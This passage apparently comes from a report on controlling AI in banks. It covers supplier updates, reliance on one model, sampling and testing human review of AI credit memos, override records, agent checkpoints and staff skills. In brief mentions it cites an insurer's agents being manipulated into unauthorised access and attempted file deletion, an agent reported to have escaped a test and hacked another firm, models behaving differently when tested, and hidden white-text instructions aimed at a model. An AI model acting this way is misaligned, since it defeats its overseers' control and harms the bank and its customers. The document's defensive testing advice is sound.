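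An engineer who compares the two runs case by case would find 14 changed results. If the loan type is recorded with each case, the engineer would also see that all six new failures are farm loans. If those failures had fallen at random among the 188 cases that used to pass, the chance of this would be about one in 270 million. The net gain of two passes means little, because an equally good system could easily score three percentage points higher or lower on another 200 files.

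The engineer might still not know what was wrong with the debt figures. A loan officer who works with farmers would know, because it is unusual for a dairy farm to have no merchant credit at the end of winter. A colleague who mostly lends to shops could easily miss the problem.

If the bank receives 300 farm applications a year and the software gets 60% of them wrong, 180 files will understate the applicant's debts. Because the 60% estimate comes from only ten cases, the true number could be between about 80 and 260. Even 80 would justify stopping the update for farm loans.

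The bank therefore needs a rule that, before the new version goes live, a banking expert must explain every case that used to pass and now fails, even if the total is good. In this example, the bank could accept the update for other loans, have loan officers enter farm accounts by hand, and ask the supplier for a setting that counts merchant credit as debt. The loan officers should also add more farm test cases, since the software has proved fragile there.

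Because generative AI's output can vary from run to run, the engineers should run each test case five times before and after an update. If a case passed all five times before the update but only twice afterwards, the AI has got worse at it, which a single run might have missed.

The IT team should also rerun the cases every month without telling the supplier when. If the results change and nobody has announced an update, either the bank's own systems have changed or the supplier has broken the notice clause.

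### AI that arrives in existing software

Some AI arrives in updates to software a bank already uses, without going through a new purchase. Suppose a bank's fraud investigators have used the same case-management software for eight years. A routine update then adds a short summary to the top of each alert, along with a suggestion to close or investigate it. Nobody at the bank chose this feature, tested it or added it to the inventory, and within a month some investigators may read only the summary.

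APRA found that AI is increasingly built into software, platforms and developer tools, which can hide the underlying model and its providers. Following the handbook, Fintech News Singapore recommends asking every supplier whether its product contains or connects to AI, especially when a contract comes up for renewal. A check at renewal would miss features added later, so the contract should also require suppliers to give notice when they introduce AI.

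Engineers can switch off new features by default and read the release notes before switching any on, but they may not be able to tell which features matter. An investigator would see the risk in a harmless-sounding "smart sort" option, because alerts at the bottom of the list often wait until the next day, by which time the stolen money may have gone. Investigators also need a simple way to report a new button or an unfamiliar paragraph, because they may be the first to see it.

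ASIFMA objected that applying full AI controls to every supplier would greatly expand the work, since most suppliers will soon use AI somewhere. It also argued that a firm should not have to check in detail AI that runs entirely inside a supplier's business and that the firm neither bought nor manages. This is fair for a supplier whose staff use AI to write emails. The argument is weaker if the AI's output reaches a customer or affects a bank decision, because the bank can suffer the loss even if it doesn't control the AI. A bank can sort most cases by asking where the output goes. The fraud summary affects whether an investigator stops a payment, so the bank should test it like a new purchase, using past alerts whose outcome it knows.

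### Several products, one model

A bank may have five AI products from five suppliers and still depend on one company. The document software, credit summary, complaints chatbot, fraud summary and coding assistant could all run on the same foundation model. If the model's provider has an outage, all five stop. If the provider changes the model, all five may behave differently on the same day, and the change may surprise the suppliers as well as the bank.

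APRA found that some firms relied heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI. It wants firms to map the whole supply chain, including their suppliers' suppliers, and to check whether they could realistically replace a critical provider. For models in general, the Federal Reserve's guidance says a bank should assess their combined risk, including their reliance on common data, assumptions or methods.

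Errors that two products share are harder to notice than an outage. Suppose the bank uses one product to extract an applicant's debts and another to check the extraction. If both run on the same model, both may overlook the merchant credit, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The engineers can find out which model each product uses, and the bank can use the 200 cases to check whether the two products fail on the same files.

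Using two providers reduces the dependence, but the bank then has to test and monitor both. Switching between them also takes work, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. For most products, a tested manual fallback is probably enough. A second provider makes more sense for a service the bank could not run by hand for even a day, such as screening every card payment for fraud. The IT team can list the services that would stop if a provider failed, and the business owners have to say how long they could manage without each one.

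### What a small bank can do

A lender with 40 employees has less power to negotiate with suppliers than a large bank, and it may have nobody who can spend 113 hours on test cases. It can reduce the work in three ways.

Small lenders that use the same software could pool their test cases. If ten lenders contributed 20 files each, every lender would have 200 cases for about ten hours' work. A supplier would also find it harder to refuse a notice clause if all ten asked for it. However, lenders define things differently. One may count merchant credit as debt and another may not, so each lender has to check the shared answers against its own rules and keep a few private cases for its specialities. The group should discuss only test results, because discussing prices or cut-offs could break competition law.

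The ten lenders could share an outside validator. Five days' work at £1,200 a day would cost £6,000, or £600 each. The lenders should choose and pay the validator, because a validator who depends on the supplier for work has a reason to be lenient. The shared report would cover only the product, so each lender would still have to check how it uses the software, including what happens when a data field is empty.

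A lender can limit the software to the types of application it handles well. Suppose the lender receives 2,000 applications a year, 100 of them for farm loans. Entering the farm accounts by hand, at 20 minutes each, takes about 33 hours a year. Writing ten farm test cases would take only five hours, but the tests might miss a fault, and someone would have to review the results after every update. If the lender's only agricultural specialist has just retired, it is safer not to use the software for farm loans.

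Small firms can also save time by using standard forms. ASIFMA asked MAS for simpler templates for small firms. The MindForge handbook includes an "AI Card" on which a supplier describes a product's purpose, limits, training data and monitoring. ITFA (2025), a trade-finance association, has published a framework for financial firms and suppliers, with a sample model card and an overview of what to require from suppliers. With a standard form, a small lender does not have to write every question itself, and a supplier can give all its customers the same answers.

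Someone at the lender still has to read those answers. If the supplier writes on the card that it tested the software on "small-business accounts", a loan officer should ask how many of those businesses were farms.

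## How to make expert review of AI outputs catch errors

Every arrangement described so far relies at some point on a person noticing errors in the AI's output. A loan officer reads the bakery's credit summary, and a payments expert checks a sample of repaired transfers. Researchers have tested how well professionals do this, with worrying results. An expert looking for flaws before launch can spend weeks on one system, while someone reviewing its daily output may have 12 minutes for a document that is nearly always right.

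### What the experiments found

In a study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used an ordinary system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override an AI.

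Discrimination is especially hard to see in a single case, because a loan officer who looks at one declined woman cannot tell whether the system would have approved a man with the same income. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether the officer would notice that a dairy farm's debts are missing. But it does show that a bank can give trained professionals the final say and get almost no protection from doing so.

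Older research suggests that a reviewer's changes are more likely to help when the reviewer is more accurate than the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mostly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Working together usually improved the result when people were more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, adding people usually made the result worse than the AI's alone.

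Two field experiments in lending, both from before generative AI was common, fit this pattern. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied a car-loan company that randomly assigned applications to automated or human underwriting. The automated loans earned about 10% more profit and had a default rate about 7% lower. In *Machine + man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) gave a random group of lenders a slider to adjust an AI credit score. These lenders had better credit results than lenders without it.

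The two results are compatible because the car-loan experiment compared people with a machine, while the slider experiment compared a machine alone with one that a person could correct. A lender may know that a customer has just lost its largest contract, which no database records yet. But an underwriter who has only the model's data probably has little to add.

None of these experiments tested a loan officer reading a credit memo from a 2026 model. If newer models are more accurate, the pooled results suggest that a reviewer's changes will do harm more often. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because the obvious ones are gone.

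### Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may follow wrong advice, such as approving a loan because an AI-written memo wrongly calls the borrower's cash position strong. A reviewer may also miss a problem, such as a fraudulent transfer that an investigator never opens because the software did not flag it.

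Even diligent reviewers can develop automation bias when errors are rare. Suppose a loan officer reviews 35 credit memos a day and 1% of them contain a serious error, which is about one bad memo every three working days. If the officer compares every figure with the accounts, 99 of every 100 reviews change nothing, and their manager sees only a growing queue. After a few months of this, it is reasonable for the officer to start skimming.

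Fear of blame can also discourage officers from overriding the AI. An officer who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the system, but one who wrongly overrides it has to explain the loss alone. Conversely, someone who has seen the AI make one embarrassing mistake may distrust it for months and reject good recommendations.

The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft lists several false assumptions that weaken oversight, including that human involvement makes it effective. The draft's example of an insurer shows how quickly a queue for review can form. The insurer's underwriters receive about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment. AI now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, a task that used to take one to three days, and the underwriters review it. If a careful review took 12 minutes, the reviews would take 800 hours a month. A manager who expects the full time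 saving from the AI will not want to pay for those hours.

Training can help reviewers recognise automation bias and cognitive overload, but it does not reduce the number of outputs they have to review. At an event co-hosted by the consulting firm EY, an AI ethicist from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo said that overseers should understand both problems, as well as a system's accuracy thresholds, according to Qorus' *Financial services firms need to tighten risk controls as AI usage climbs* (2025).

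### When overrides help and when they harm

An override is a reviewer's decision not to follow the AI's recommendation. The bank can tell whether overrides are good decisions only if it records them with reasons and tracks how the loans perform.

Suppose the bakery's bank lets loan officers approve some applicants its model would decline. The bank still earns £1,740 on each repaid loan and loses £20,000 on each default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 8%. In one year the officers approve 200 such loans, and the model predicts an average default risk of 12% for each of the groups below.

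| Recorded reason | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer saw a document the model did not have, such as a signed contract | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | £143,580 profit |
| The owner made a good impression | 80 | 13 | 16% | £143,420 loss |
| All overrides | 200 | 16 | 8% | £160 profit |

The recorded reasons show that the bank should keep the overrides officers made because they had seen a contract, which gave them information the model lacked. It should stop the overrides officers made because they liked the owner, since these did no better than the model's estimate and perhaps a little worse. A manager who looked only at the total would see no benefit from overrides and might abolish both kinds.

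When an officer declines an applicant whom the model would approve, the override is harder to judge because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank can ask a second officer to decide a random sample of these cases without seeing the first decision. This measures whether officers agree, which is weaker evidence than repayment but far better than none.

The design of the review form affects how often officers override the AI. If accepting a memo takes one click while overriding it takes a page of explanation and a manager's signature, officers will accept more memos, including some they doubt. A fairer form requires one line for either decision. An officer who accepts the memo could cite the page of the accounts that supports the debt figure, which at least makes them open the accounts.

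The FSB's draft recommends looking for patterns in these records, such as reviewers who consistently approve without changes ("rubber-stamping") and reviewers who override so often that the AI may be pursuing the wrong aim. Neither rate proves anything by itself, because a perfect reviewer of a nearly perfect system would hardly ever intervene. If 1% of memos contain a serious error and an officer notices 60% of those errors, the chance of passing 500 memos in a row without an objection is about 5%. An officer with such a run may have been lucky, but their manager should review a few files with them.

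### The doubts about the human in the loop

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 21 May 2026) reports that regulators consider human oversight of individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they used AI. One version of the article attributes these views to executives of the Bank of England and the FSB, while another names the Bank and IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators.

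A month later, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an agent is unlikely to be realistic, and that more sophisticated governance may be necessary. Firms had already urged a shift towards testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes at the Bank's roundtables, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Firms would also save money if supervisors stopped expecting a person to read everything, but they could still be right.

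Other authorities were pushing in the opposite direction. On the day Alexander's article appeared, Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported that the European Banking Authority was meeting national supervisors to make sure bankers adequately oversee the work AI is taking over. The regulator's concerns include repetitive tasks in the middle and back office, where managers hope for some of the largest savings.

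The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, asks for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB also dropped the June draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents do not reason as people do. This change is sensible because a manager can usually rely on an employee to fill the gaps in a vague instruction with common sense, while an agent may fill them in a way nobody expected.

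The officials doubt that having a person approve each output is a good control, and the experiments support them. But the manager responsible for the process still has to know how often it goes wrong, so somebody has to read some of the outputs. The law may also require human involvement, as the EU AI Act will for credit scores of individuals, regardless of whether people or machines are more accurate on average. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop that treated the human in the loop as one part of a quality-assurance system, along with adversarial testing and an auditable record of decisions.

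The FSB's draft describes six forms of human oversight. They differ a great deal in how much reading they demand:

| Form | What people do | Where a bank might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | A large business loan |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when something looks wrong | A chatbot that passes on frustrated customers |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors other work | Thousands of credit memos |
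| Human in command | Set the limits of what the AI may do | The payments agent |
| Kill switch | Stop the system or reduce what it may do | Automated trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals from the people affected | A declined loan |

The FSB defines the first form, "human in the loop", strictly. A bank that uses the term for a process in which officers see only the referred cases is using the second form for the rest. Contestability deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the bakery's owner knows its debts better than any reviewer at the bank. A letter that states the figures behind a decision lets the owner check them for free.

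### How many memos to read

Suppose a bank's generative model drafts 5,000 credit memos a month, and 1% of them contain a serious error, such as a missing debt. Reading every memo at 12 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or about seven people's full working time, so the bank decides to read a random sample.

Each memo has a 99% chance of being free of serious errors, so the chance that 300 random memos are all free of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A sample of 300 therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one serious error, and many firms would stop the calculation there.

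If 1% of memos contain an error, reviewing 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 60%, the chance that a given memo contains an error and the reviewer finds it is 0.6%. The chance of finding at least one in 300 memos then falls to 1 − 0.994³⁰⁰, or 84%. To get back to 95%, the bank has to review about 498 memos, since 0.994⁴⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05. At 12 minutes per memo and £45 an hour, this takes about 100 hours a month and costs about £4,500.

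Even then, the sample does not protect the borrowers. Of the 50 bad memos that month, about five are in the sample, and the reviewers find three. The other 47 still influence lending decisions. A bank can use a random sample to measure how well the system is working, but can't rely on it to filter out bad memos.

Expert review is useful for measuring the AI's error rate. With 498 memos and an error rate of 1%, reviewers should find about three errors a month. If the rate rises to 3%, they should find about nine. The bank could investigate whenever they find six or more. This rule would raise a false alarm in roughly one month in twelve and catch a rise to 3% in its first month about 88% of the time. Investigating whenever reviewers find at least one error would hardly distinguish a 1% error rate from a 3% one.

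To catch more errors, reviewers have to look where errors are likely. Suppose experience shows that 500 of the 5,000 memos concern seasonal businesses and that these contain 25 of the 50 errors.

| What reviewers read | Memos | Hours | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 300 | 60 | 1.8 |
| A larger random sample | 498 | 100 | 3 |
| All memos on seasonal businesses | 500 | 100 | 15 |
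| Every memo | 5,000 | 1,000 | 30 |

The targeted review finds five times as many errors for the same effort, but it cannot replace the random sample because it would miss a new fault that affects only dentists. A bank with 160 hours to spend could read all the seasonal memos and 300 random ones, and accept a lower chance of detecting new faults. A banking expert should choose the target group and update it as the faults change.

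All these figures depend on the 60%, and most banks have no idea what their own number is.

### How to measure and improve the catch rate

The simplest way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant some. A senior loan officer copies closed files, puts one realistic mistake in each memo and mixes the copies into the review queue. Airport security uses the same method when it projects images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags. The reviewers should know that the bank does this but not which memos it has changed. Closed files are safer than live ones because nobody will make a loan based on a planted error that reviewers miss.

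At ten planted errors a month, the bank has 50 after five months. If reviewers caught 30, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 46% to 72%. At 46%, the bank would need about 650 random memos rather than 498. Five months is also too short to rank individual reviewers, because each may have seen only a handful of planted errors.

Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the ones the AI makes. Engineers may plant impossible dates and misspelled names, which reviewers catch easily. A loan officer would plant more realistic errors, such as reassigning a £60,000 loan from the director's company to the director personally, or describing a one-off insurance payment as sales growth. Reviewers who catch 90% of the engineers' errors may catch only 30% of the loan officer's.

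Once the bank can measure the catch rate, it can test ways to raise it. One is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. The software opens the bakery's accounts and asks the officer for existing debts, the change in turnover and the main reason the loan might fail. It displays the memo only after the officer has answered, and marks where the two differ. An officer who has just written that turnover was flat, apart from an £18,000 insurance payment, is unlikely to accept a paragraph about strong growth. If the officer read that paragraph first, they might look at the accounts only to confirm it.

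The extra step might take five minutes per memo, or about 40 hours a month for 498 memos. To see whether officers catch enough additional errors to justify that time, the bank should try the step with half of them and plant similar errors in both groups' memos. With 50 planted errors per group, a rise from 60% to 75% in the share caught could still be chance, while the same rise with 150 per group would be fairly convincing. For large loans, the bank could also have an underwriter assess the whole file without the memo, perhaps for 40 files a month at half an hour each.

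Time per case is easiest to measure, since the software can record how long a memo stays open. An officer who closes 30 memos in ten minutes has not reviewed them. But longer reviews don't always catch more errors in total. If the bank cuts the review from 12 minutes to six, officers can read twice as many memos in the same hours, and they will find more errors overall as long as they still notice over 30% of them. The errors they miss at six minutes will mostly be those they could spot only by checking a second document, such as a guarantee that contradicts the memo. These may be the expensive ones, so the bank should weigh errors by what they could cost before it sets a target for review time.

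Reviewers also need to see that their objections have consequences. The bank could use the monthly error count to decide when to stop the system. At six errors, the head of small-business lending and the validator would have to explain the rise within a week. At ten, officers would go back to writing the memos themselves until the cause is clear. With an error rate of 1%, the count would reach ten about once in 900 months. The FSB's draft allows for stages between full operation and shutdown, so if eight of the ten errors concern seasonal businesses, the officers could write only those memos themselves.

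### Agents that act faster than people can review

A credit memo has no effect until someone reads it, but a payments agent may finish its work before a reviewer opens the log. Suppose the agent that repairs 400 failed transfers a day takes 25 steps for each, such as looking up an account or comparing two names. Reading all 10,000 steps at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours. In its draft, the FSB accepts that real-time human monitoring of agents becomes impractical as their use grows.

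A bank can still limit how much damage an agent does before a person can react. Suppose the agent mishandles a new type of rejection message and sends one wrong payment every 30 seconds. If the engineer on duty needs 15 minutes to see the alert, understand it and stop the agent, 30 wrong payments will have gone out, worth £45,000 at £1,500 each. If the bank is willing to risk £15,000, it can allow no more than ten repairs of any one type in 15 minutes and hold the rest in a queue. The limit delays almost no repairs on an ordinary day, when rejections of many types arrive over several hours. The payments expert has to specify which types exist and when a sudden rush is normal, for instance after a public holiday.

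Checks before each of an AI agent's actions can run at the agent's own speed. In July 2026, MAS and a group of firms published a white paper on such checks, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) describes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. The case studies involve firms such as OCBC, Visa and Mastercard, and firms have applied the framework to agent-assisted payments and treasury operations. Several of these companies want customers to trust agents with payments, so their case studies are a better guide to how the checks work than to how often the checks fail.

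A checkpoint for the payments agent could test whether the amount matches the original instruction, whether the customer has paid this account before and whether the names match. An ordinary program can run these tests in a fraction of a second. If the names do not match, the program holds the payment and a payments expert decides. This is one way to build the triggers that the FSB asked for in October. The expert has to keep the list of triggers short, because an employee with 150 approvals to give in a day will soon give them by reflex.

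Checkpoints catch only the problems their designers anticipated, and an agent may find a way around them. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The Express Tribune mentions the OpenAI agent that escaped a controlled test in July and hacked another AI company. A stop button that only sends the agent an instruction is therefore not enough. Engineers should be able to cut off the agent's credentials from outside, and they should practise doing it.

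Some failures involve several firms at once, so a reviewer inside one bank could not see them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that AI agents could amplify market volatility and pressure on cash if many of them respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Suppose treasury agents at 20 banks all read the same rumour and move deposits out of the same small lender. Each bank's reviewer would see a prudent decision. Breeden suggested studying market-wide limits or kill switches, and said the Bank was running simulations with other central bankers to learn what makes agents herd. Breeden also said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so there is probably still some time.

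### Whether a second AI can do the checking

If people cannot review every AI output, a second AI system could do it for them. Shaping Tomorrow reports that IOSCO's May 2026 toolkit notes both experiments with "AI as a judge", in which one system oversees another, and growing concern about control and accountability. The FSB's draft says that detecting an agent's errors may require another AI, and that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

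An AI checker can help loan officers find more errors in less time. In the earlier example, 50 of the 5,000 credit memos have serious errors. If a checker flags 80% of the bad memos and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, the officers have 40 bad memos and about 248 good ones to read. They can read these 288 in 58 hours, and if they notice 60% of the errors, they find 24. With a random sample of 498 memos, they find three in 100 hours. They may notice more than 60% if the checker shows which figure caused the flag, or less if they get used to false alarms, which make up 86% of the flagged memos.

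The checker also strengthens automation bias, because reviewers are inclined to trust a memo that one AI system produced and another passed. Ten bad memos remain among the roughly 4,700 it did not flag. Because errors are so rare in this group, officers who catch 60% of the bad memos they read would have to read a random sample of more than 2,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one. Testing the checker with planted errors takes much less of their time. Officers only have to write the errors, and the bank can then run 100 of them through the checker overnight and see how many it flags.

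These figures assume that the checker does not make the same errors as the model that wrote the memo. If both overlook merchant credit, and this causes half the serious errors, the checker misses those 25 and flags 80% of the other 25, so it finds 20 bad memos instead of 40. This can happen even if the two run on different foundation models, because both may have learned a textbook definition that this bank does not use.

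The FSB's draft makes a related point about benchmarking, which helps most when the other output comes from different data or a different method. The best checker for the debt figure may be a short program rather than a language model. The program could add up the regular loan payments in the applicant's bank statements and compare the total with the debts in the memo. The quality of the memo's writing would be very unlikely to affect the result, but the program could not judge whether the memo is fair to the bakery.

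A bank should also keep testing the checker after it goes live. Breeden referred to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so good results before launch may not last. The planted errors should arrive through the same channel as real memos, at the usual times and in the usual numbers. Some should contain hidden instructions, because white text instructing the first model to call a business low risk may also influence the checker.

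## Which skills are missing and how firms can fill the gap

These checks need loan officers who can write a realistic error, engineers who can cut off an agent's credentials and validators who can test a second AI. Many firms say they lack such people. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 41% of financial firms named a lack of AI talent as an obstacle to adopting AI, slightly more than the share that named poor data.

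A bank can't tell from that figure alone which skills it lacks. A shortage of "AI talent" could mean a loan officer who can't question a score, a data scientist who has never read a loan agreement, a validator who can't test an AI agent, or a director who accepts whatever is presented. Each shortage needs a different remedy, and a bank can test for each in a day or less.

### Bankers who cannot question an AI system

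A loan officer has to be able to find out what information a model used, recognise a case unlike those it learned from, and judge when to override it. They do not have to be able to build the model.

*When Banking Changes Faster Than Bankers* (Vedanthi and Moorthy, 2026) distinguishes AI literacy (knowing what AI can and cannot do) from AI competence (being able to question, escalate or override its output in one's own job). An employee can earn a certificate and still be unable to challenge an AI recommendation, so the paper suggests testing employees on realistic cases. Moorthy runs Revature, which trains technology staff, and may benefit if banks find that their employees lack skills. The advice is still sound, and a bank can follow it without buying anything.

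The test takes about an hour. The officer reviews four closed files with the model's scores, two of them sound and two with a hidden problem. One of the problem files could cover a haulier with a 2% probability of default whose fuel costs have doubled since the developers collected their data. A good officer would ask whether that data included any firms with profits that thin. Without the sound files, someone who objects to everything would pass. An officer guessing at random would still have a one-in-six chance of picking the right two files, so the officer should also explain what is wrong with them.

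Few banks regularly train all their staff to manage AI risks. Deloitte published an AI governance index in July 2026, based on answers from 135 senior leaders at large banks. A third of the banks gave staff only occasional training in managing these risks or none at all, while 15% trained all staff and refreshed the training regularly. Suppliers report a similar weakness. Of the 131 that rated their clients for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% said the clients had little or no expertise in explainability tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a score. A general course may help a bank meet the EU's rules on AI literacy, but it won't teach a loan officer what to ask about the haulier.

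### Technologists who do not know banking

The surveys hardly measure this shortage. In Deloitte's index, the lowest rating for people and skills describes a bank where traditional risk staff who know little about AI oversee its use. The highest describes a team with deep AI expertise and risk skills. Neither description mentions whether the data scientists understand lending.

Recruitment may be making the problem worse. KPMG UK polled 150 leaders of British financial firms, according to Newswav's *UK finance firms to boost hiring in 2026* (2026). City AM's *Financial services set for hiring spree for AI experts in 2026* (2026) reports that these firms most wanted AI skills when they hired people from outside finance. An excellent engineer from a games company, for example, may still assume that a closed loan is a repaid loan.

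Much of the AI work in financial firms requires banking knowledge. American Banker's *Bankers say talent gap is in deploying, not building AI* cites 2024 research by Evident, which ranks financial firms on their use of AI. Of the AI roles at 50 firms, 40% were in implementation, 31% in data engineering and 26% in development. People who fit a model into a lending process have to know how that process works, including its undocumented parts.

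A technologist should be able to say what each important data field shows about a borrower's situation, or know whom to ask. A firm can test this by printing the records of ten past loans and asking a data scientist to explain what happened with each. For example, one loan might have closed on 3 May with nothing owing, on the same day that the customer took out a larger one. The database records the first loan as repaid, but the customer may have been unable to afford it and used the second to pay it off. A data scientist who flags the pair and asks a loan officer about it passes the test, even without knowing the answer.

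### Validators and auditors who cannot test newer AI

The best evidence of a skills shortage is about the people who check AI independently. APRA found that many risk and audit functions at the large Australian firms it examined in late 2025 lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI. The problem was particularly clear with AI agents, automated decisions and AI-assisted coding, and checks often lagged behind deployment. "Many" is vague, and the finding may not apply to smaller firms or other countries. But it is more credible because APRA doesn't sell training and examined the firms directly instead of relying on a questionnaire.

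In the Evident research, too, only 3% of the AI roles concerned model risk, or about one person for every 32 in the other three groups. The true imbalance is probably smaller, because banks may not count their ordinary validators as AI staff.

A validator of newer AI must be able to measure how much its answers vary, attack it with hidden instructions, and trace a long chain of actions back to the first mistake. A bank can test these skills by having an engineer plant a weakness in a copy of the payments agent that has no access to real accounts, then giving the validator one day with it. The validator has to make the agent send a payment it should have held, repeat the failure, and show in the log where it began. The bank can test an auditor by asking them to check, without the developers' help, whether a fault the developers say they have fixed is really gone.

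If the validator fails because nobody can provide a safe copy of the agent, the bank lacks a tool. APRA was right to mention tools as well as skills, because a bank that addressed only skills could send people on courses and leave them unable to use what they learned.

A bank with weak AI validators should not count on its supervisor to find the problems they miss. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 57% of authorities in advanced economies and 75% in emerging and developing economies said that limited expertise or resources hampered their monitoring of AI.

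### Directors who cannot challenge management

In January 2026, Bank Director's *2026 Risk Survey* (2026), sponsored by the accounting and advisory firm Baker Tilly, polled 257 leaders of American banks with less than $100 billion in assets. A third said they did not understand agentic AI at all, and 2% called themselves very knowledgeable. Board chairs and independent directors made up only 31% of the sample, so the figures describe bank leaders in general. APRA found that many boards were also still developing the technical knowledge they needed to challenge management on AI risks.

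Bank Director argues that leaders need only a basic understanding of AI. That is probably right, as long as they understand enough to notice when a paper leaves out something important. A director doesn't have to know how an agent works to ask what it may do without approval, who can stop it and when they last practised doing so.

A bank can test a director by removing one important fact from a two-page board paper on one of its systems. The paper could report "no incidents this year" without saying that management counts only outages as incidents. The director has 15 minutes to write down questions, and passes if one of them would reveal the missing fact.

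Many firms would rather hire people who already have AI knowledge. Newswav reports that 57% of the KPMG respondents planning to hire at board level said AI capability was their biggest focus. A new director with an AI background can help, but the other directors may start leaving every AI question to that person, who may know little about credit.

### How far to trust the figures

Deloitte, Baker Tilly and KPMG all sell advice on the problems they measure. They can make a gap look large without inventing anything, because they choose the questions and the cut-offs. Deloitte's headline figure, that 87% of banks could improve their AI governance, includes every bank below the top of four tiers. On people and skills, just over half were in the bottom two tiers, which is still a large share but much less alarming.

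Survey respondents may have their own reasons to report a skills shortage. Deloitte drew 111 of its 135 responses from a commercial survey panel that targeted senior staff, such as chief technology and data officers, who can cite a skills gap when they ask for a bigger budget.

Other claims come from companies with an even more direct interest. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, puts the shortage of digital workers in American banking at 350,000 in *Banking's talent crisis is now a strategic risk* (2026). GSDC, which sells certificates, reports in its *AI Risk Compliance Jobs Report 2026* (2026) that 68% of adverts for AI risk jobs ask for a certificate in AI governance.

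Surveys can also understate a gap, because people who cannot question an AI system may not realise that they can't. In Deloitte's panel, 16% of the senior executives gave answers that put their bank in the top tier overall, but none of the 24 heads of AI governance in a separate Deloitte survey did. The two groups worked at different banks, so this doesn't prove that the executives were too optimistic. Both groups averaged 60 out of 100 on people and skills.

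Job adverts are a useful check because they record what employers do. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), which uses data from the labour-market firm Lightcast, reports that adverts for AI jobs in financial services rose by 77.4% in 2025, while adverts for all jobs in the sector rose by 12.8%. AI jobs reached 5.4% of the sector's adverts, which implies a share of about 3.4% the year before. PwC also sells advice, but advert counts depend less than survey results on how questions are worded.

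These numbers show strong demand, but establishing a shortage would also require data on how long the jobs stay open and how fast pay rises. Harnham's *Why Fintech’s AI Talent Pool Is Smaller Than It Looks* says that people who combine AI and finance skills are scarce and take longer to hire, but Harnham is a recruiter and earns money from difficult searches. Official labour statistics are not much help because they are grouped by occupation and don't show, for example, which underwriters can question a model.

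It is fairly certain that banks want many more people with AI skills and that independent checking is a weak point. The size of the skills gap is much less certain, and nobody has properly measured how many technologists understand banking.

### Six remedies and what they cost

Firms seem to see the shortage mainly as a hiring problem. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, only 17% of firms named a lack of AI training as an obstacle, far fewer than named a lack of talent. Hiring is only one option, and it may be the slowest.

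Suppose a bank has eight technical staff and 12 banking experts who spend part of their time on AI. Each expert earns £80,000 a year and each technical specialist £100,000, and all of them work 220 days a year. The costs below cover staff working time but not teachers' or recruiters' fees, and the time estimates are rough assumptions.

| Remedy | What the bank does | Cost | Time before it helps |
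|---|---|---|---|
| Teach bankers about AI | Five days for each of the 12 experts | £22,000 | One month |
| Teach technologists banking | Ten days in lending, payments and collections for each of the eight | £36,000 | Two months |
| Hire someone with both skills | One senior recruit | £120,000 a year | Six to nine months |
| Rotate staff | One banker and one technologist swap departments for six months and work at half speed | £45,000 | Six months |
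| Pair specialists | Six pairs, each working together for ten days a year | £49,000 a year | Two weeks |
| Buy outside help | A 20-day review at £1,200 a day | £24,000 per review | One month |

Teaching bankers about AI is cheap, and it works best when the examples are the bank's own mistakes. A loan officer will probably learn more from a morning spent reviewing five memos that misled the credit committee than from a lecture on neural networks.

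**Technologists should learn banking** mostly where the work happens. A data scientist who spends two days listening to collections calls will hear borrowers explain why they stopped paying, and those explanations aren't recorded in any database. The department has to agree to the visit and make time to answer questions.

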